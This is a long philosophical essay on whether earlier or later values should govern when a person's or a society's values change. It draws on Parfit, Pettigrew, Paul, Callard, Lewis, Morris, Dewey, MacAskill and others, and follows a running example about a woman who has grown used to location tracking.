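*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains one argument for siding with the old values. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

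Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But if a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging, because addiction clouds his judgment. The older nobleman is thinking clearly, yet Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and her cynical husband is at most that man's "later self".

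This depends on a view of what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit thinks being the same person consists of links such as memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. He compares people to nations. Historians can divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England without asking when one country ended and another began, and a life can be divided in much the same way.

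The case shows at most that other people can owe something to an earlier self, not that the earlier self had better values. A young reactionary could have made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and she would be bound for the same reason. Parfit's view can also count against old values. He thinks his view makes it more plausible that a promise becomes less binding on the person who made it as that person changes. Hanna didn't even make a promise in 2010. If she has changed enough to count as a later self, she has even less reason to feel bound by what she told a friend about map apps.

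### How much say should each self have?

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, judges each possible life by the preferences the person would have while living it. Hanna would rate her life at 9 if she owned the glasses and at 8 if she refused them, so on this view buying them is better for her. The ratings of 2 and 3 don't count, because each is about a life that the Hanna giving it would not be living.

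To see why he ignores those opinions, suppose instead that Hanna would detest both lives equally, at minus 20, if she refused the glasses, and love both equally, at plus 20, if she bought them. She wouldn't prefer one life to the other in either case, but she would obviously be better off buying the glasses, because she would then love her life. Pettigrew makes a similar point with two pills. One makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes him hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. He will prefer the ice cream whichever he picks, but he should clearly take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

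Perhaps the two Hannas would agree if both were well informed. Some AI researchers hope for something similar from "extrapolated values", meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Bykvist is doubtful. Information helps when someone wants a thing only if he will still want it later, as when a bachelor wants to marry only if he would still like being married. But ideals don't depend on that condition. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in ten years even if he has stopped caring about it by then, so learning that he will stop caring gives him no reason to want it less now.

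One weakness of Bykvist's rule is that it requires comparing how strongly two possible people like their lives. He argues that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we say that one friend loves her partner more than another loves his. We can do this when the difference is large, but nobody could reliably tell a 9 from an 8. The rule also favours anything that makes people easy to please, so a device that left its owners delighted with whatever happened to them would beat every alternative. Bykvist restricts the rule to lives that are equally worthwhile on other grounds, but Hanna would need some further standard to know whether her possible lives are. The rule also covers only what is good for her, and leaves out the strangers her glasses would film.

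Pettigrew lets present values count as well. He treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with her present self as the current chief executive. In his view, she should choose the option with the highest weighted average of these selves' ratings.

Suppose Hanna now rates life without the glasses at 7 and life with them at 3, and that she will live with her choice for nine more years. She will rate each of those years at 9 if she buys the glasses and at 8 if she refuses. If all ten years count equally, buying scores (3 + 9 × 9) / 10 = 8.4 and refusing scores (7 + 9 × 8) / 10 = 7.9. By this measure she should buy them, although she dislikes the idea now, because her later ratings cover nine of the ten years.

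Research on police recruits suggests that training makes them value conformity more, so people can partly choose their future values by choosing their surroundings. If old and new values count equally, a woman in a misogynist society might do best by learning to approve of it, even if she could have made the society a little fairer instead. Pettigrew calls that conclusion monstrous. He thinks we suspect people who adapt their values in this way of having sold out, even when the change is harmless.

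His remedy is to give future selves less weight the further their values are from the present ones. If each of Hanna's nine years as an owner counts a third as much as the present year, buying scores (3 + 3 × 9) / 4 = 7.5. If she refuses, her values hardly change, so those years keep their full weight and refusing still scores 7.9, which means she should now refuse. The remedy also handles a milder version of the nobleman's case. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that in retirement he will want his children to have it. The older Fernando can't prevail just by wanting the money back more intensely, because his wishes get less weight as his values become more extreme.

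Past selves can matter too. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest and decided to become a physicist. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, because the university place she has just won depends on sacrifices she made for music. He compares her to a student who considers the wishes of her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal to educate her.

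None of this fixes the weights exactly. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his book, Pettigrew admits that it leaves "a lot of wiggle room". A more serious problem is that closeness to one's present values has nothing to do with merit. The man with a low opinion of women doctors would have to give his future self less weight the more thoroughly he was going to reform. The remedy may also appeal partly because of status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already in place. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, but Hanna would already have to know which values are impermissible.

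### When nobody can fill in the numbers

So far Hanna has known how she would feel in five years. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know this when making some of their most important decisions. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), Dracula offers you a single, irreversible chance to become a vampire. You can tour castles and interview vampires, but you can't find out what being one is like without becoming one. Becoming one would also change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes their core preferences. Her real-life example is having a first child.

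Other people's testimony helps less than one might expect. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul adds that all your friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell you it is fabulous. But they are judging with vampires' preferences, and they might well say the same if the change had been a disaster by their old standards.

Wearing the glasses is a much smaller change than becoming a vampire, and Paul accepts that people can just try small novelties and see. This works for a new kind of food, but less well for a device that gradually changes its user. After a month, Hanna would be deciding whether to return the glasses using values that wearing them had already begun to change. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who used social media less for three weeks wanted it a little less afterward.

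Paul's argument applies to choices that depend on what the new life would feel like, and Hanna may have other reasons for refusing. If she objects to the glasses because they would film people who hadn't agreed to it, she already knows they would do that, and wearing them for a year would get her used to the filming without teaching her anything new.

### Trying to acquire a value

People sometimes set out to change their own values, and it is hard to see how that could be rational. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, develops this difficulty from an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values someone already holds, they are only working out what they were committed to all along. For example, someone who joins a gym because they care about their health has gained a new habit but not a new value. But if the new value is unconnected to their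 old ones, it seems merely to have happened to them, and they can't take credit for it.

Callard argues that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music. He can't yet hear what is good in it, and he knows this is a defect in him, so he keeps listening and measures his attempts against what a person who loved music would hear. In this process, which Callard calls aspiration, the learner's partial grasp of the value gives him a reason to go on from the start, but the full reason becomes clear to him only if he succeeds.

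This is the strongest argument for judging a change by the new values, but it covers only people who were trying to acquire those values. Hanna never aspired to be relaxed about tracking. A shy man who works at letting friends see more of his life might say he had learned something about trust, but she can't point to anything she was trying to learn. Aspiring to a value also doesn't guarantee that it is worth having. A recruit to a violent gang may try hard to feel the contempt for outsiders that older members feel easily, and see his remaining sympathy as a defect.

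### Sour grapes

Other changes happen because people stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they were sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this fable and used it to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have.

Elster distinguishes the fox, whose taste changes without his noticing, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might. Nor does the fox's taste change because he has learned something about grapes. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the city will probably still prefer it after moving away, but the fox would probably like grapes again if the branch dropped within reach. So one way to detect an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option. If Hanna says that privacy is overrated,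 then switches at once when a rival app offers the same timetable without the tracking, her opinion was probably an adaptive preference.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they seem to have felt no anger about it, since they knew no other way of living. Later they demanded clean water and electricity. Nussbaum concludes that people can be content with a situation that isn't acceptable. Here the new values seem a better guide than the old ones, since almost nobody would say that learning to want clean water had corrupted the women.

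Critics object that the idea lets outsiders dismiss any preference they dislike. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who veil and live in partial seclusion. They complained about some of the restrictions but also valued the standing they gained by following them, and they understood what they would lose by defying them. Narayan argues that calling these women dupes overlooks how carefully they were choosing among the options they had. The charge can also be made against old values as well as new ones. Hanna's friends could say that her principles in 2010 were sour grapes too, because the early apps were slow and she was bad at using them. And some adaptation is sensible, as when a man of thirty-five gives up hoping to play professional football.

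Nussbaum replies that we should judge societies by what people are able to do, and leave them free not to do it. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, but a starving person has no such choice. A government following this advice would provide piped water or open a school, but wouldn't punish people for not using them. This answers much of the complaint, though somebody still has to decide which options matter enough to guarantee. Used with care, the concept of adaptive preferences justifies asking people again what they want once they have a real alternative, but not deciding for them.

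### How the change came about

The fox, the music lover and the gang recruit suggest that it may help to look at how people came by their new values. Pettigrew describes two atheists who each want a priest when they are dying. Bill, a lifelong atheist who took pride in facing death without religion, is overcome by terror on his deathbed. Brenda sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome, returns to it day after day, and finds God, then is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Pettigrew thinks it is acceptable for Brenda to call a priest because her values have changed, whereas Bill still holds his old values and is only tempted to act against them. But even if Bill's values had changed, many people would trust Brenda's new faith more than his, because fear produced his.

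Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, builds on this kind of judgment in her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on how it happens, regardless of what the new values are. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert, suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and wears down its members with drugs and psychological pressure. Finley watches whatever a video site recommends and is obsessed with jazz within weeks. Ammann asks how far each of them directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel had that control and Elsa didn't, while Finley falls in between because nobody forced him to watch the videos but the site was designed to keep him watching.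 In her view, AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

People who judge changes this way usually ask whether the person was well informed, whether anyone pressured her, whether she was free to dissent, and whether she could go back. Hanna's case only partly meets these conditions. She didn't know how many companies would see her movements. Nobody threatened her, though her friends' expectations pushed her along. She was free to object, but she no longer heard anyone else do so. She could switch the app off tonight, though she would face some awkward questions.

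A change can be legitimate without passing every test. Parenthood can't be undone, and if Paul is right, nobody can be fully informed about it beforehand. Children get most of their first values from adults who know more than they do and have power over them. The tests work better as reasons to be more or less confident in the result than as requirements.

The process can't be all that matters either. If a button could instantly make everyone hate war, pressing it would fail every test of the process, yet plenty of decent people would press it. Someone could also read widely, argue freely, take her time and still conclude that the poor deserve to starve. The case for looking at the process is more limited. The Hanna who would rate the glasses at 9 and the Hanna who would rate them at 2 will never agree about the result, but they can agree that the shop shouldn't have lied to her about what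 the glasses do.

A critic will say that the tests are values too, and rather modern, liberal ones. In a strict religious order, a novice may learn by obeying, and his teachers may regard outside opinions as a temptation and pressure as discipline. They would say that Daniel's way of learning leaves too much to his own judgment. Technology could also change how much people care about the tests. After years of letting apps decide for her, Hanna might find it tedious to be informed and see nothing wrong with how she came to feel that way. We would then face the same choice between old and new values, but about what counts as a fair process.

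Defenders can admit that the tests are values but deny that this disqualifies them. Callard points out that nobody can assess their own values from outside all of them. Someone who holds three values can ask whether a person with only the second and third would also adopt the first. But she can't use the answer to decide what to do, because she isn't that person. If relying on a value disqualified a test, it would also disqualify the critic's complaint.

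They can also argue that the tests appeal to anyone who thinks she might be mistaken. A hiker who isn't sure of her map has a reason to want accurate signposts and a way back, wherever she is going. Even the novice's teachers accept more of this than they admit. If a rival sect won him over with drugs and lies, they would condemn the method as well as the outcome, and could expect people outside both groups to agree. Similarly, voters who disagree about much else can usually agree that officials should count the votes honestly.

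This won't persuade someone who is certain that he is right. The teachers can reply that deception is wrong only when it leads people away from the truth. To answer them, a defender of the tests has to say that deceiving people is wrong even in a good cause, and still wrong after a generation has got used to being deceived.

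## What is the case for values that do not change?

If someone says that deceiving people would still be wrong after everyone had got used to it, they are treating at least one value as valid regardless of what anyone thinks. The writer C. S. Lewis argued that everyone has to rely on such values, including people who set out to replace them.

Lewis (1944) begins *The Abolition of Man* with an English textbook that told pupils that a tourist who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis feared that pupils would conclude that all value judgments only describe feelings, and that none of them matters much. He contrasts this view with the belief that some things deserve approval or contempt whether or not anyone feels it, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle, the Stoics, Christianity, Hinduism and Chinese thought. He calls this belief, and the traditional morality that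 goes with it, the Tao, from the Chinese word for "the Way". Lewis admits, for example, that he doesn't enjoy the company of small children, and he regards this as a defect in himself, like being tone-deaf.

### The Innovator

Lewis imagines an "Innovator" who wants to clear away traditional sentiments and keep only values that have a rational basis. He tests this position with the example of dying for a good cause. The Innovator may say that such deaths are useful to the community. But they are useful only to the people who survive, and a man who asks why he should be the one to die needs a further reason. The Innovator can't appeal to honour or love, having already dismissed them as sentiments. Facts alone aren't enough either, because "This will save your neighbours" leads to "do it" only if the man already accepts that his neighbours ought to be saved.

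The Innovator may instead appeal to instinct and say that people have a natural urge to preserve the species. Lewis answers that people's urges conflict, so anyone who ranks one above another is using a standard that didn't come from the urges. He also doubts that this urge exists. Parents want to protect the baby in the room, but the feeling weakens as they imagine more distant descendants.

Lewis concludes that the Innovator got his concern for future generations from the tradition he is attacking, which also taught people to honour their parents and deal justly. He needs a reason to keep one part and drop the others. Suppose an executive at the company behind Hanna's transit app calls privacy a superstition that gets people killed, because ambulances would reach people sooner if everyone shared their location. He is relying on a duty to save strangers, which he didn't find in his data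 and would struggle to defend against a colleague who called it a superstition too.

This is a good argument that nobody can replace all their values at once, since they would have nothing left to judge the replacements by. Lewis also claims that if the parts the Innovator rejects have no authority, the parts he keeps have none either, but that doesn't follow. A reader can find a misprint in a dictionary by using the rest of it, and Rawls's method lets people give up one judgment because it conflicts with others they trust more. The executive may be wrong about privacy, but he doesn't contradict himself just by ranking it below saving lives.

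Lewis allows traditional morality to develop from within, but he distinguishes a real moral advance from a mere innovation. The Christian rule to do as you would be done by was an advance on Confucius's rule not to do to others what you would not like yourself, because anyone who accepted the older rule could see the newer one as an extension of it. Nietzsche's morality is an innovation, Lewis thinks, because it makes sense only to someone who first rejects traditional morality entirely. He compares the advance to advising a man who likes his vegetables fairly fresh to grow his own, and the innovation to advising him to eat bricks and centipedes. For Lewis, a legitimate reformer shows that a rule conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental, or that it fails to express the judgment behind it. He concedes that it can be hard to say where this kind of criticism ends and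 the destructive kind begins.

To pass this test, Hanna would have to justify using the app by something she already cared about in 2010. Saying only that nobody cares about privacy any more would give her earlier self no reason to change.

### People who choose everyone else's values

Lewis also argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power some people have over others. The owner of an aeroplane can refuse to carry passengers, and an enemy can use one to bomb them. Each generation also has power over the next, and Lewis imagines a time when a few planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, can give all later generations whatever conscience they choose. Earlier teachers were themselves bound by the morality they handed on. Lewis compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and compares modern conditioning to poultry-keeping, in which the birds know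 nothing of the keeper's purposes.

The Conditioners must decide, for example, whether people should go on feeling a duty to posterity. They can't consult their own sense of duty, because they regard it as one more product that somebody could have made differently. Lewis thinks they would be left with whatever they happened to want, which might depend on their digestion or the weather. He doesn't assume they would start out bad, but if they turned out to be kind, it would be luck.

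But real people with power over others usually keep their ordinary values. A mother knows that she could bring up her son to be cruel, and she still thinks kindness is better. Lewis could agree with her, because she regards kindness as binding on herself as well as on her son. His argument applies only to someone who treats every value, including her own, as material to be reshaped. He accepts that a person could give up the whole idea of value without contradicting herself. So he has shown how much someone must give up to deny that any value is valid, but he hasn't proved that any value is valid, and he doesn't claim to have.

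### Whose list?

At the end of *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis lists maxims from ancient Egypt, Babylon, India, China, Greece, Rome and elsewhere, under headings such as general beneficence and duties to parents. He took them from whatever sources were at hand, and few people would now support some of them. Under one, from Plato, a citizen who can't persuade his country to change its orders must obey quietly, even if it has him beaten or sends him to die in a war. Nearly all the maxims come from written traditions, so they reveal little about what slaves or most women thought.

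Lewis replies that he isn't trying to prove anything by common consent. He says even universal agreement wouldn't prove these principles to someone who can't see that they are reasonable. This answers the complaint about a biased sample, but it leaves no neutral way to settle what belongs on the list. If two people who both respect the tradition disagree about obeying the state, each can claim to understand its spirit better.

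### What the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise

The Catholic Church has an authority that interprets its list. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on protecting human beings in the age of AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes that Catholic social teaching is open to development and in dialogue with history and the sciences, yet "enshrines a core set of unchanging truths". The central one is the dignity of every person.

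He distinguishes four meanings of dignity. Moral dignity depends on how a person behaves, social dignity on her living conditions and the respect others show her, and existential dignity on how she sees her own worth. These three can rise and fall. The fourth, which he calls ontological dignity, belongs to her simply because she exists and because, in his view, God created and loves her. No failure, sin or humiliation can reduce it.

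A person's worth therefore doesn't depend on what she produces. Leo XIV calls it especially insidious to think that people must earn their worth and that more efficient people count for more. If worth had to be earned this way, a translator would be worth less each time translation software improved. He also repeats his predecessor Francis's warning that if people stop looking for values rooted in human nature, those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated public. Someone who thinks rights rest on more than agreement could tell that public it was mistaken, which would be hard to do if agreement were their only basis.

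People who think values should be open to revision often point to slavery as proof that morality can improve, and the Church's record seems to support them. Leo XIV acknowledges that Church institutions owned slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages. In the early modern period, at rulers' request, popes regulated and legitimised forms of subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". The Church did not formally and absolutely condemn all slavery until the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII. Leo XIV asks for pardon in the Church's name, but he maintains that it had always affirmed the dignity of every human being, even though it took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was wholly incompatible with that dignity.

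He distinguishes a constant value from people's changing grasp of it. In the simple cases, someone only learns a new fact, as Hanna might about who sees her records. Slavery is a harder case, because nobody in the nineteenth century discovered that slaves were human. Christians had to see what a belief they already professed required of them, much as a chess player can know all the rules and miss that her opponent has a forced win. Some had seen it long before, including the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa, who condemned slaveholders for claiming to own beings made in God's image.

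Van de Poel and Kudina might instead call this value adaptation and say that the meaning of dignity changed. Lewis's test gives some support to Leo XIV's description, because Christian opponents of slavery could argue from a premise that Christian slaveholders also accepted. But a constant value, like Stigler and Becker's constant tastes, can fit any history if every change counts as better understanding. Defenders of a constant value should therefore say beforehand what would count as abandoning it, as a return to slavery surely would for dignity.

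The distinction is also little comfort to people who suffered while the Church misunderstood its own teaching. Leo XIV treats that past failure as a reason to look for similar ones now. He points to human trafficking and to the poorly paid workers who label data and review disturbing material for AI companies. Elsewhere in the letter, he calls the theory of just war outdated. People who hold dignity constant should still expect to change some of the rules they derive from it.

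### Does dignity decide anything?

A value worded to last for centuries may be too vague to settle a real case. Leo XIV concludes from human dignity that euthanasia is gravely wrong, while Oregon's law allowing assisted dying is called the Death with Dignity Act. His four meanings of dignity explain part of the disagreement. Supporters of the law are often thinking of how a dying person sees her own life, while he means a worth that no illness can reduce. But to get from that worth to a ban, he needs a further premise, such as that nobody may give up her own right to life, and someone who accepts that everyone has this worth can still reject that premise.

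Dignity is more useful for ruling out certain reasons than for choosing between patients. Some of the imaginary patients in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues had committed violent crimes. If, as Leo XIV holds, dignity doesn't depend on a person's right or wrong choices, nobody may pass over a patient on the grounds that his crimes make his life worth less. But a doctor may still have to choose between someone who has waited longer and someone who would live longer with the kidney, and dignity gives her no basis for preferring either.

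It gives Hanna a similar partial answer. Leo XIV warns that whoever collects data on people's movements and purchases gains the power to predict and influence what they do. He wants people to be able to understand and contest decisions that algorithms make about their credit or jobs. A reminder to leave for the bus raises no such problem, but he would condemn a lender who secretly used where Hanna spends her evenings to refuse her a loan. She still has to decide for herself whether four minutes a day are worth the tracking.

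### Each age and its values

Lewis expected critics to say that traditional morality merely reflected the "agricultural rhythm" of our ancestors' lives. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) developed such a theory, tracing changes in values to changes in how people get energy.

Morris begins with an evening in a Greek farming village in 1982, when he was a student on an archaeological dig. An old man called Mr. George rode by on a donkey while his wife walked next to him with a heavy sack. When one of the students asked why she wasn't riding, Mr. George said she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks this answer and his own surprise at it came from two different systems of values. He identifies three such systems in the past 20,000 years. The energy figures below come from a review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*.

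| Main source of energy | Kilocalories per person per day | Hierarchy | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 5,000 | Mostly rejected | Fairly well tolerated |
| Farming | From 5,000 to about 36,000 | Accepted | Less tolerated |
| Fossil fuels | About 120,000 in rich countries | Mostly rejected | Hardly tolerated |

Morris attributes the differences to competition between societies. Foragers who resented a domineering leader could walk away, but farmers who left would lose their fields. Farming also needed many workers doing different jobs. Farming societies whose members accepted rank grew richer and stronger, so others copied them or lost to them. Industrial societies did better when they used everyone's talents. This process didn't require people to choose their values for these advantages, and most held them sincerely. Morris infers that philosophers who look for one perfect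 system of values are wasting their time, and that the values people now hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon.

If Morris is right, much of Lewis's list records what farming societies needed their members to believe. But explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. Trading towns may have taught arithmetic because merchants who add correctly stay in business, but their sums were still right. The comparison only partly helps Lewis, because arithmetic helps merchants by being correct, whereas on Morris's account hierarchy helped farming societies by filling granaries and armies. Anyone who still believes in hierarchy, or in equality, therefore needs another reason for it.

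### Can people see their own values this way?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Morris in the same book. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), she argues that people can't hold a value if they see it only as what their economy requires. A historian can describe the villagers' values from outside, but the villagers have to live by them. Suppose Mr. George's wife asks why she should walk, and he tells her that farming societies do better when wives defer to their husbands. He has explained why people expect her to walk but given her no reason to think they are right. If she believed only this, she might keep walking out of fear or habit, but she would no longer value the arrangement.

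Korsgaard and Lewis disagree about where values come from. According to *Valuing humanity*, a discussion of her ethics, Korsgaard rejects the idea that values are "out there" in the world for people to discover by intuition. She thinks obligations come from a person's "practical identities", the descriptions of herself, such as mother or friend, under which she finds her life worth living. Acting against one of these identities is, in her view, a kind of self-betrayal. But Korsgaard and Lewis both deny that people can live by their values while regarding them as merely products of something else.

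This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Morris's theory as a guide to life. It is a weaker argument that values are permanent, because a farmer who sincerely believed in rank could have fully met Korsgaard's condition.

Morris denies that there is a single correct set of values behind the ones people hold, and he accepts some uncomfortable consequences. Ranalli (2016) reports in *Fueling Value Change* that Morris considers the Taliban's repressive values wrong only because they are out of date. Morris also argues that Rawls's test of justice, in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it, gives different results in different ages. Morris thinks people would choose equality in a fossil-fuel society but hierarchy in a farming one.

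Ranalli objects that Morris has confused the society most likely to survive with the one a person would want to join. Rome lasted for centuries, but that did little for its slaves, and someone who had to live in a farming society might prefer the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect. Morris could answer that a stronger neighbour would soon conquer a society like theirs. But then the person would be accepting hierarchy to get safety and food, which foragers and factory workers also want.

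On this reading, Morris's reply fits something like Leo XIV's distinction, since people would want the same few things in every age but need different arrangements to get them. Ranalli suggests that security and autonomy are likely to last, and Morris exempts a few values that he attributes to human biology. But these values are as general as dignity and leave just as much to decide.

### Doubts about the history

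It is hard to know what most people in the past valued. Ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and modern ones live on land that farmers didn't want. In farming societies, the elite did most of the writing. The LessWrong review notes that even in classical Athens, only about one person in ten could read a little. Much of the evidence about peasants therefore comes from archaeology and social scientists who visited villages in the twentieth century.

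There are also exceptions to the three types. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a critical review, cites the classicist Richard Seaford's objection that classical Athens doesn't fit the farming type. Ranalli adds that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors often became the rulers of farming societies, and that slavery can't have been necessary to farming because some farming societies did without it. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that what matters is how much simplification a problem needs. That is a fair defence of a broad trend. It is a weaker defence of the claim that energy determines values, because even a few lasting exceptions suggest that farmers had some choice. (Athens is a mixed example, since its citizens governed themselves but owned slaves and excluded women from politics.)

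One of Morris's stories shows how easily a changed preference can look like a changed value. As a graduate student he went to Kenya with a companion, determined not to behave like the colonial anthropologists who had underpaid local people to carry their belongings. They soon found they couldn't manage alone and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this as evidence that he had to adopt the values of a farming society. Pitetti thinks Morris had only become more aware of the values he already lived by in England, where he also depended on the labour of people in poorer countries. It is also possible that Morris valued equality as much as ever and hired help because fetching water took all morning.

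Ranalli finds some evidence of a value that doesn't change with the energy supply. People in many ages have resisted domination, from foragers who mocked arrogant young hunters to peasants who rose against their lords. In the 1640s, some Chinese peasants called themselves "Levelling Kings" and demanded to know who had given their masters the right to call them serfs. Such open challenges were rare, and most rebels in farming societies seem to have wanted a better king. But people who resented their place often had good reason to keep quiet, and few of them could write, so their views may be missing from the record. Morris's story also leaves out the view of Mr. George's wife, because the students put their question only to him.

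## What is the case for letting values change?

Dewey thought people should test a value by what happens when they live by it, so he would have wanted to hear from Mr. George's wife. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he complains that people form beliefs about nature with great care but take their beliefs about value from custom or from whatever they happen to enjoy.

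### Desired and desirable

Dewey distinguishes what people desire from what is desirable. When we say that someone has eaten some berries, we report a fact, but when we call the berries edible, we predict how they will affect anyone who eats them. Similarly, Hanna likes her transit app, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to. If she calls the app desirable, she is predicting that it will keep serving her well once she understands how it works and what follows from using it.

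He treats general values as hypotheses too. A principle such as honesty tells people how to respond in certain conditions, and they should revise it if acting on it turns out badly. He compares moral laws to the laws of physics, and thinks people shouldn't cling to either regardless of what happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives an everyday example. A woman who loves ice cream keeps getting stomach aches and discovers that lactose is the cause. She thinks through whether to give up ice cream, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, and chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and pills are a nuisance. She now likes it for reasons she understands, and she will think again if it disappoints her.

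Dewey doubts that eternal values could guide particular decisions, just as an architect learns nothing about a particular building from the idea of a perfect one. When people do get definite advice from an eternal value, he suspects that the advice comes from a custom of their own society, which then escapes criticism. The Church institutions that owned slaves while professing the dignity of every person fit this suspicion.

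He doesn't want people to discard what they have inherited, because past experience supplies the tools for judging new situations. He accepts that a complete break with custom would probably end in chaos, but he thinks people are too conservative to attempt one. He is more afraid that new conditions will break up old customs from outside, and he thinks people make this more likely when they insist the old standards are still adequate.

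The main difficulty with Dewey's method is that people need a standard to judge the results. Almost anyone would count a stomach ache as a bad result, but a slaveholder could have reported that slavery was working very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone. That would condemn slavery, but the idea that everyone counts is itself a value, and the slaveholder would not have learned it from his financial results. A follower of Dewey could say that this value has also been tested many times, since societies that ignore some of their members keep running into revolts and other trouble. But someone who cared only about the masters would see those revolts as a reason to add guards rather than to end slavery.

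### If the values of 1800 had been final

Huemer (2016) points out in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that no country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards. Many societies then accepted slavery, which is now illegal in every country. In 1804, the vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks.

If people in 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, they would have preserved honesty and the love of children, but most would also have preserved slavery, many without suspecting it was wrong. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nearly every past generation held some values that later people found abominable, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to hold none.

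This argument judges the past by present standards, but that is a problem only for someone prepared to defend slavery. Anyone who thinks abolition was an improvement has to admit that a whole society can be wrong about something important without noticing.

The argument is weaker against people who want to fix only a few values. Someone who in 1800 had made only the rule against torturing children permanent would have lost nothing by it. The Americans who abolished slavery, one of their country's oldest practices, put the ban in their Constitution so that later majorities would find it hard to undo. So the history of slavery is a reason to keep the ability to correct mistakes, but not to welcome every change.

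MacAskill's larger worry is lock-in, in which one set of values lasts for a very long time because later people can no longer revise it. Rulers have tried this before, but they died or lost wars, and their successors had different ideas. MacAskill fears that advanced AI could remove these obstacles, because a regime could have machines that don't age enforce its values. Good intentions would not make this safe, since well-meaning people can also be wrong, and their mistakes would last just as long. He would prefer a world that preserves many moral outlooks so that people can keep comparing them.

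He also argues that abolition was not inevitable, and that slavery might have lasted much longer if a fairly small number of campaigners had not organised against it. If so, people can't count on time alone to correct their errors.

### The reversal test

People may also defend their present values just because they are used to them. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for this bias, in a discussion of whether to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. If someone thinks it would be bad to have more of something, the test is to ask her whether it would also be bad to have less. If she says yes, she believes that the present amount is about right and should be able to explain why, because very few of the possible amounts can be the best one.

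LessWrong's entry *reversal test* applies the test to the human lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or give a strong reason to think the present length is ideal.

Hanna could try the test on herself. Suppose she thinks her phone should share exactly as much about her as it does now. If she also thought the current amount was right in 2015 and in 2020, when the phone shared different amounts, she has probably been defending whatever she was used to.

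The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the burden. Hanna might say, for instance, that any change in either direction would upset arrangements her friends depend on. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that it works poorly when, for example, the present amount is at the end of the scale. It makes no sense to ask someone who opposes allowing even one slave whether she would oppose having fewer than none.

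A defender of existing values could also meet the burden by showing that some process had kept them suited to people's circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson believes such a process worked for most of human history but that people have since broken it. If he is right, letting values change freely is dangerous.

### Cultural drift

In his blog essay *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares humanity to a driver who will leave the road if the car goes too fast for the bends or the steering responds too slowly. He argues that human societies have stayed on the road through a kind of natural selection. People copied one another's customs, and cultures whose customs harmed them died out or were absorbed by their neighbours. This works only if there are many different cultures, bad customs have serious consequences, and change is slow enough for selection to keep up.

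Hanson thinks that all of these conditions held in 1700 and that none holds now. He makes this comparison in the essay and in an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

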